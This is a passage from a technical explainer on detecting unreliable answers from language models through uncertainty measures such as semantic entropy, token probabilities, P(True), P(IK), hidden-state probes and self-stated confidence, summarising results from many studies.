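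2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the groups sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C), with the sum running over all groups C

The entailment has to hold in both directions, so "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" go into separate groups. The language model that judges entailment needs the question as input, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?"

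The program compares each answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need from nine comparisons, if they all have the same meaning, to 45, if they all differ, and each comparison may take two entailment checks. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once, and they consider about five samples plenty.

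Suppose we sample three answers about sotorasib: "KRAS G12C" with probability 0.30, "It targets KRAS G12C" with 0.06 and "KRAS G12D" with 0.24 (invented numbers). The two G12C answers form one group with a total probability of 0.36, and the G12D answer forms another with 0.24. Dividing each group's total by their sum, 0.60, gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats.

Real calculations also adjust for length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.25 and four give 0.06, although the model was equally sure of every token. Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 0.5. They say this has little theoretical justification but worked in their preliminary experiments. The adjusted values can add up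 to more than 1, which is one reason for the division in step 3.

The 2023 version of the method averaged the log probabilities with equal weight for every sample, while the 2024 version weights them by probability. In theory the two have the same expected value, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the newer one works much better. They also fixed bugs in their code that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

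Many commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities, but an auditor can still compute a discrete version of semantic entropy from text alone. This version replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the sampled answers. In the sotorasib example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64 instead of 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well as the full one.

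### When entropy and agreement disagree

For the bridge, the four years have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their contributions to the discrete entropy are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28 nats. The table compares this with other ways ten answers can split.

| Split of ten answers | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 |
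| 9/1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7/3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7/1/1/1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5/5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4/3/2/1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Entropy and sampling agreement rank the 5/5 and 7/1/1/1 splits in opposite order if answers in different groups contradict each other and the user received the most common answer. The 5/5 split looks more doubtful by agreement, which is 0.5 compared with 0.7 for 7/1/1/1, but less doubtful by entropy, which is 0.69 compared with 0.94.

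This happens because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. Agreement is the same for 7/3 and 7/1/1/1, but entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.94 when the three minority answers all differ in meaning. If two questions each produce only two groups, the two measures always rank them the same way.

The verdict can therefore depend on which measure the auditor chose. A rule that requires a hedge when entropy is above 0.8 would flag the 7/1/1/1 split and pass the 5/5 split, while a rule that requires one when agreement is below 0.6 would do the reverse. Agreement seems the better choice for judging a single unhedged answer. A model that gives its answer only half the time is about as likely to give a different one, and it would be odd to excuse the missing hedge because there was only one rival answer.

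Like the share of the most common answer, entropy describes the question, not the answer the user received. In the 7/1/1/1 case, it is 0.94 for both the common answer and the stray ones. The 9/1 split is more worrying because its entropy is low. A rule based on entropy would probably accept an unhedged answer, yet one user in ten gets an answer that nearly all the other samples contradict. An auditor who relies on entropy should at least check which group the user's answer is in.

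Entropy is more informative about how the model's doubt is spread across answers. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely answers that would be just as unpredictable. This is 2.0 for the 5/5 split, 2.6 for 7/1/1/1 and 3.6 for the bridge example. A low number above 1 suggests that the model is switching between a few answers, while a high number suggests that it is making up a new one each time.

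### The founding test

Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy on 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary maths word problems (SVAMP). Some of these datasets include passages that contain the answers, but they withheld the passages because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study.

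Six open models answered in single sentences: three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct. Pairing each model with each question set gave 30 combinations. Each model also gave one answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1, as its best guess, and GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong against the reference answer. The researchers then measured how well the entropy of the ten samples predicted whether the best guess was marked right.

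| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The comparison with entropy over wording is the best evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, because both methods measure the spread of sampled answers and differ mainly in whether they count paraphrases as different.

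The test included every kind of wrong answer, even stable ones that entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method finds unstable wrong answers. They also argue that unstable errors must be a large part of all errors, since the trained classifier could in principle detect stable errors too and still did worse. This argument is less convincing, because the classifier was a simple logistic regression trained on a few hundred questions per set and may just have been weak.

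### Long answers

A biography makes many claims, so two versions of it will rarely mean the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The entropy would then measure uncertainty about what to mention rather than about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by turning each claim into questions. A language model first splits the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where was she born?" for a claim that someone was born in Leeds. The original model then answers each question three more times. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

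The researchers tried this on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted for long text. When the researchers discarded the claims scored as most doubtful by each method, semantic entropy left the most accurate set until about 20% had been discarded, after which P(True) was narrowly ahead.

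This is encouraging, but 150 claims about 21 people is a small test. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography, and then has to compare them. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the method's mistakes came from the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

The researchers had to ask GPT-4 to answer in as few words as possible, because its answers otherwise tended to be long and heavily hedged. They also gave a question the maximum entropy if more than half of its answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". Refusals therefore count as doubt in this measure, unlike in the contradiction formula.

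Including the original claim ties the score only loosely to the text under judgment. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the split is 3/1 and the entropy is 0.56. If one of the three had supported the claim and the other two had agreed on something else, the split would be 2/2 and the entropy 0.69. The unsupported claim would therefore look less doubtful than the partly supported one. An auditor can avoid this by also counting how many new answers contradict the claim.

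### Results for newer models

Later results are less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets. Every method was given the same answers, generated by four newer open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The table shows the average AUROC for semantic entropy and three alternatives on the paper's eight sets of question-answering tasks.

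| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Entropy over wording, adjusted for length | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a contradiction classifier | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Average token improbability of one answer (perplexity) | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

Semantic entropy ranked last of these four methods for every model. It even did worse than entropy over wording, which it had outperformed by ten points in 2024.

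The change of models is probably only part of the explanation, because the set-up changed too. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten. They judged entailment with RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. Their average also includes multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, which the 2024 test left out.

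Semantic entropy did better on TriviaQA, the dataset the two tests share, with an AUROC of 0.791 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.709 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.715 for Qwen3 8B. Entropy over wording still scored two to four points higher. One likely reason is that the benchmark treats TriviaQA as a short-answer task. Answers of only a few words leave few paraphrases for grouping to remove, but the entailment model can still make mistakes.

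On mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.51 and 0.52 for the Llama models, and 0.58 and 0.62 for the Qwen models. The benchmark prompts models for step-by-step solutions, so a strict entailment test may put nearly every sample in its own group, even when the final numbers match. As with SelfCheckGPT on competition problems, comparing only the final answers should help.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored between 0.54 and 0.58 for the two Llama models and Qwen3 8B. Low scores are unsurprising on this dataset because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it.

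These results suggest that 0.79 is not the general accuracy of semantic entropy. They also come from fairly small open models and may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. An auditor should measure the method's AUROC on the model and kind of question at issue before relying on it.

### Errors in grouping

If the groups are too fine, answers that agree are counted as disagreeing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three samples they print, two gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The reference answer was 1998, so all three were right. But a year doesn't entail an exact date, so the program put the year in a separate group from the full dates and wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. A 2/1 split has an entropy of 0.64, nearly as high as a coin toss. The contradiction formula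 would have counted all three as agreeing.

Groups can also be too coarse, which hides real disagreement. On a question about what encephalitis inflames, the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the two differ in this context, and they strongly recommend reading some of the groups before using the method in a product.

How often these errors occur depends on the entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. For the biographies, they found that DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to recognise entailment, gave better results. DeBERTa tended to miss some true entailments, so they relaxed the rule to let two answers share a group if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

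The relaxed rule groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", which fixes the BSkyB problem, but it also makes the result depend on the order of the answers. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although those dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the program compares both dates with it and puts all three answers in one group. If an exact date comes first, the other date starts a new group. The strict rule avoids this as long as the entailment model makes no mistakes.

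Two published values of semantic entropy are comparable only if they were computed with the same entailment model and grouping rule. When judging a single answer, a person can read the ten samples and correct the groups by hand.

### Too few samples make the entropy too low

Even when the answers are grouped perfectly, the discrete formula tends to underestimate the true entropy, because it only counts answers that appear in the sample and a small sample will miss some of the rarer ones. If a model has ten equally likely answers to a question, the true entropy is 2.30. Ten samples will contain only six or seven different answers on average, and the formula will give about 1.77.

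McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this effect on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown for a real model, so they used the value from 100 samples as a stand-in and compared it with estimates from ten samples. The usual formula's estimates were too low on average. The full version of semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, did not solve the problem because its values closely followed those of the discrete version.

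#### Correcting for unseen answers

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. A standard method, known as Good–Turing, looks at the species caught exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that nobody has caught yet. It estimates the coverage, which is the share of the total probability that the observed groups account for, as

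c = 1 − f/n

where f is the number of groups that appear once and n is the number of samples. For the bridge, only 1908 appears once, so c is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the estimated chance that the next sample would name a new year.

The ecologists Chao and Shen turned this into a corrected entropy. Each group's share p(C) is first multiplied by c, which gives a reduced share q(C). The corrected entropy is then

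H = −Σ q(C) log q(C) / [1 − (1 − q(C))ⁿ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that a group of that size appears at least once in n samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare groups, because each one sampled also represents rare groups that the samples missed.

For the bridge, the correction raises the entropy from 1.28 to 1.45. The 7/1/1/1 split has three groups with one sample each, and its entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.43, while the 5/5 split stays at 0.69. The correction therefore widens the conflict between entropy and agreement. It also magnifies some grouping errors. If nine samples give an exact date and one gives only the year, the correction raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53, although the answers don't conflict.

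Good–Turing fails when all the sampled answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that also uses a softer count of meanings, based on the entailment probabilities between every pair of answers. Two answers that partly match can then count as something between one meaning and two. The hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or the soft count alone when every answer differs.

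The hybrid came closer to the 100-sample value than the usual formula did in all 20 combinations of model and question set. It cut the mean squared error by about one third to two thirds. For Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69 on biomedical questions and from 0.09 to 0.06 on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set. The real errors may be somewhat larger, since even 100 samples can miss rare answers.

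*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the unseen probability differently. It starts with a guess, m, for the total probability of all unseen answers. It multiplies the observed shares by 1 − m and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then uses these adjusted shares to calculate how much probability a sample of the same size would be expected to miss, and finds the value of m that equals the result. For the bridge, assuming one unseen year, m is about 0.11, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.1.

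In simulations with ten samples, SENECA had the lowest average error of eight methods whenever there were more possible answers than samples. In those cases, when all answers were equally likely, its typical error was 0.49, compared with 1.39 for the usual formula.

#### How much the corrections help

A more accurate estimate of semantic entropy isn't necessarily much better at finding wrong answers. If every estimate were too low by the same amount, correcting them wouldn't change the AUROC. McCabe and Huang tested this on six sets of questions and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. SENECA and several older corrections all did better than ordinary semantic entropy, but five of the corrected methods had AUROCs within 0.001 of one another. McCabe and Huang acknowledge that the advantage was smaller than in the simulations.

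The soft count of meanings did better than SENECA when used alone as a measure of uncertainty, and it was among the best methods in the 2025 study. So a rough count of the different meanings a model's answers might have seems to be at least as useful as the exact entropy.

The corrections matter more when a verdict depends on a fixed threshold. An auditor who takes five samples will tend to get lower entropies than one who takes 20, and might excuse an answer that the other would fault. A correction reduces this difference, but it can't detect doubt that doesn't show up in the samples. When all the samples happen to agree, the usual formula and SENECA both return zero.

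## Confidence read from the model's probabilities and internal states

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute an auditor needs to check each answer. Some of the numbers a model computes while producing a single answer also indicate how likely that answer is to be wrong. Reading them takes very little compute, but it usually requires access to more than the answer's text.

### Token probability

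The simplest of these numbers is the probability the model gave to the words it produced, adjusted for length as in semantic entropy:

confidence = exp[(1/n) Σ log p(i)], with the sum running over the answer's n tokens

Here p(i) is the probability of token i given the question and all earlier tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity is 1 divided by that mean. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged the log probabilities because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, so a plain sum would have partly measured length.

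Token probability, like entropy over wording, mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact. If "Paris" is a single token with probability 0.4, and the model's other replies name the same city but begin with "It's" or "The", the reply "Paris" has a confidence of only 0.4. In the sotorasib example, the wrong letter "D" also has a probability of 0.4, but the alternative is a different drug target.

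Averaging over tokens can also hide doubt, because the one token that decides whether the answer is true barely affects the score. If the model ends a nine-token sentence with its answer, "D", and gave each of the other eight tokens a probability of 0.99, the confidence of the sentence is 0.90.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, reduced this problem by scoring only the tokens that state the answer. On TriviaQA, averaging the scores over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.60 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.66 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Taking the lowest score among the answer tokens raised these to 0.75 and 0.79. On Winobias, where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, no version of token probability gave an AUROC above 0.61.

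Reasoning models cause the same difficulty here as they do for sampling. Once a model has reached "G12D" in its reasoning, it may give "D" a probability close to 1 in the final reply.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, computed at each step. It reflects how the model divided probability among the tokens it didn't choose, which the chosen token's probability alone doesn't show. It still treats different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes.

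Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, turned token entropies into what they call the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They first collect the token entropies of answers that a judge has marked correct. For any value x, F(x) is the share of those reference entropies that are no higher than x. A new answer then scores

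CES = √[F(mean token entropy) × F(highest token entropy)]

If an answer's mean token entropy exceeds 60% of the reference values and its highest token entropy exceeds 95%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or 0.75. A higher score means more uncertainty. Including the highest entropy lets one very uncertain token raise the score even when the mean is low. An unsupervised version takes its reference values from all answers, right and wrong, and does about as well.

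Villani and colleagues tested the score on eight question sets and ten models, six of them open models with up to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. They report that it is statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several samples. They base this claim on ranking 17 methods on each of the 80 combinations of question set and model. The unsupervised CES had an average rank of 6.29, and the best method had 6.16. But their test counts two methods as different only if their average ranks are at least 2.78 apart, so a method with an average rank of 8.9 would also have tied with the best. The lack of a detected difference therefore doesn't show that the methods perform equally well.

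The AUROC values are more informative. This table shows the published figures for two of the models, averaged over the eight question sets. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses how similar the answers are to each other instead of sorting them into separate groups.

| Method | Answers needed | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score, unsupervised | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
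| Perplexity | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

For these two models the claim roughly holds, since one answer gave about as much information as several. But all the methods were mediocre, and the new score improved on perplexity by only half a point or less on the 100-point scale. The new score's AUROC on individual question sets ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. The researchers also scored the same 500 answers that supplied the reference values. This overlap probably matters little for the unsupervised version, which never uses the right-or-wrong labels, but a lead this small should be tested on new data.

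Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the score loses power on answers shorter than about ten tokens, which include many factual replies. They also note that a false answer given with high probability can look just like a true one.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a measure that would depend on an answer's content and not its phrasing. They worked mainly with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

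P(True) measures a model's confidence in one answer at a time. A program shows the model the question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability the model gives to "(A)". This largely avoids the problem of paraphrases, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally true.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) could separate right answers from wrong ones, but it was badly calibrated and often stayed near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved this separation. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. All the models judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible.

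Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved P(True) on short-answer tasks, but helped less with code and multi-step maths. This version uses several answers, so part of its success comes from sampling.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after post-training. The models' probabilities looked poorly calibrated, but recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

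P(True) performed less well in later tests by Orgad and colleagues. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.66 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.73 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On Winobias it was 0.45 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit to the model and trained both together to predict the label from the question.

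The table shows the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model. When it was trained only on trivia, it did well on arithmetic but much worse on most other tasks.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
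| GSM8K (maths word problems, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without added context.

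A high P(IK) could just mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models of equal size with different pretraining data, then looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only model B got right. For model B, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but the gap is small, at about six points, and much of what P(IK) measures may be general difficulty.

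### Linear probes and semantic entropy probes

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer uses as input. A linear probe estimates something about the answer from one of these lists:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability. A researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, such as answers marked right or wrong, without changing the language model.

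Orgad and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts correctness depends heavily on which token it reads. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the reply. It reached 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, 0.10 above the best score from token probabilities.

Such a probe needs an answer key for training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoided this by training probes to predict semantic entropy. Kossen, Han and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their discrete semantic entropy, and labelled the question high or low using the cut-off that best divided the values into two groups. The trained probe needs only one hidden state for each new question.

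The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had generated its answer. This is the best evidence that a single pass contains information about how much the model's answers would vary across repeated samples.

To check what the probe was detecting, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although none of its training questions had come with a passage.

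Some of the high scores may simply reflect the type of question. BioASQ, the biomedical set, contains many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could do well there just by recognising the question type.

### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Truthfulness probes often fail on questions unlike those in their training data. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on another, most did better than guessing, but token probabilities alone would have done nearly as well. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

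Other studies also found that probes transfer poorly. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right about half the time on other datasets, no better than chance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks and found that they used largely different features of the hidden states. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods gave no reliable, transferable indicator of truth. In some settings, asking the model worked better than probing it.

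*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, found that in more capable models, probes trained on simple true and false statements transferred well to short question answering. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and did not test the largest commercial systems.

Semantic entropy probes seem to transfer better than correctness probes. On datasets left out of training, Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes scored eight to ten points higher for short answers from three small models, and two to eight points higher for models with 70 billion parameters. This may be because a correctness probe can learn which topics in its training set the model usually gets wrong, which may not help on other datasets. Semantic entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers.

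### Was the sign available in a single pass?

A model that answers once has no access to the other 19 answers an auditor may sample later, so it could seem unfair to fault its wording for a disagreement that only those answers reveal.

#### The case that it was available

In the sotorasib example, the model's first pass gives probabilities of 0.6 for "C" and 0.4 for "D" before the program picks either letter. Reading these probabilities directly is faster than estimating them by drawing 20 answers.

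This argument works best when the answers diverge at a single token. If they diverge over many tokens, their spread depends on continuations that the model hasn't yet computed. But the semantic entropy probes suggest that a model's state often predicts the spread, even at the end of the question.

Uncertainty may also be easier to detect than error because it is a property of the model. Whether the model is split between two answers depends only on the model and its input, but whether sotorasib targets G12C depends on chemistry, and a model that learned the wrong fact may have no internal sign of the mistake. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy was easier to predict from hidden states than correctness was, and they suggest uncertainty's dependence on the model alone as an explanation. If they are right, the poor transfer of truthfulness probes is only weak evidence against a usable internal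 sign of uncertainty.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single greedy answer. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half the samples.

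The probe scored only 0.61 to 0.68 on questions like the sotorasib one, where a right and a wrong answer compete about equally. This may understate how detectable the model's doubt was, because the probe had to distinguish these questions from every other type, including those with many different answers, which is harder than detecting that the model is unsure.

#### The case that it was not

A researcher's probe may find information in a hidden state that has no effect on whether the model writes "It's G12D" or "I think it's G12D". The researcher chose which layer and token to probe and used labels to fit the probe's weights, and the model had none of this help.

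The model computes output probabilities at the end of each step, and the program passes only the chosen token back as input. When the model generates later tokens, it can use hidden states from earlier positions, but it doesn't directly receive the 0.4 probability it gave "D". A hedge such as "I think" usually comes before the answer, so the doubt would have to affect the wording before the model computes the answer's probabilities.

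Poor transfer adds to this worry. If doubt about trivia and doubt about pronouns appear as different patterns, a model would need to learn separately how to express each. And if a probe detects only the type of question, as may have happened with BioASQ, it isn't detecting the model's doubt about a particular answer.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a gap of this kind in models with three to nine billion parameters. When asked for a percentage, the models reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their output probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than the stated percentages did. The study calls this a "readout failure", meaning that the models have the information but don't express it in their stated confidence. This is consistent with both sides of the argument,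 because it leaves open whether the models could have put the information into words without further training.

#### Evidence that a model can use the signal

Changing the internal signal and seeing whether the model behaves differently would give better evidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. In the four models they analysed, lower confidence in the first round was associated with more frequent abstention in the second, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other possible causes they tested.

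The causal step used 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. Subtracting the average hidden state of the low-confidence group from that of the high-confidence group gave a direction associated with confidence. Adding a small amount of this direction while the model processed new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

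This shows that something inside the model affects whether it answers, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their direction may therefore include a tendency to abstain, which would make the result less surprising. The prompt also told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which ordinary users rarely say.

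A more direct test for hedging would be to find the confidence direction using questions with no option to abstain, then change it while the model writes ordinary answers. If lowering confidence produced more phrases such as "I'm not sure" while the answers stayed the same, that would be evidence that the wording depends on this direction. The effect should also appear on types of question not used to find the direction.

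Training can improve a model's judgement of whether to attempt a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before solving a problem, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't work reliably. On maths problems, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on a measure that gives equal weight to both decisions and has a maximum of 1. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, it scored 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 for agreement among five sampled answers and the 0.75 for semantic entropy.

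A model can learn to state in words an assessment about as good as one from repeated sampling. It is less clear whether the model already had this information before training. In a comparison averaged over three training runs, a probe that left the model's weights unchanged scored 0.71, while the trained model, which also wrote a short analysis before deciding, scored 0.85. Some of the improvement may therefore be a new ability, and the model can't be faulted for not using that ability in answers it gave before training.

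On balance, the evidence suggests that a single pass often contains a sign of an unstable wrong answer, so a developer with access to the model could have flagged the error. To show that the model itself could have hedged, an auditor needs evidence that its behaviour responds to its uncertainty. The auditor can test this by asking the same questions again and inviting the model to express doubt. If the model then hedges mainly on questions where its answers vary, it can use the signal but the plain prompt did not get it to do so. Hedging on everything or nothing provides no such evidence.

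### What outsiders can measure on closed models

Anyone who can run an open model can measure all of these signals, but which ones an auditor can measure on a closed model depends on what the provider returns.

| Signal | What the auditor needs | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement and discrete semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Yes |
| Token probability, token entropy and CES | Token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them |
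| P(True) | Probabilities for "True" and "False" | Directly if the provider returns them, otherwise as an estimate |
| P(IK) and linear probes | Hidden states, and for P(IK) the ability to train the model | No, unless the provider cooperates |

Villani and colleagues obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, and Kumaran and colleagues did so for GPT-4o. These are older models, so an auditor should check whether the provider still offers token probabilities for the model being audited. A provider may also return probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step, and the entropy then leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

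If a provider returns only text, an auditor can still estimate P(True) by asking the model many times whether its answer is true and calculating the share of replies that are "yes". This takes as many queries as other kinds of repeated sampling, though each reply is only one word.

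## Confidence the model states about itself

An auditor who can see only a model's text can also ask the model to state how sure it is as a number. This takes one request, whereas measuring agreement takes ten or twenty new answers. But the number depends heavily on how the auditor asks, and most models give high numbers to both right and wrong answers.

### Ways of asking

In the simplest format, the model states its confidence as a number together with its answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to each multiple-choice question telling the model to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. The instruction defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

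Asking for confidence in a separate turn keeps the request from influencing the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had the model answer a factual question first, then asked it to rate that answer from 0 to 99. In the abstention study described above, Kumaran and colleagues instead offered ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

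A model can also state its confidence before it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a reasoning model has only the question at that stage, so it can only estimate how often it would succeed. If it solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6, whereas the ideal confidence afterwards is close to 1 for the six right answers and close to 0 for the four wrong ones. An auditor judging a particular answer therefore needs the confidence stated afterwards.

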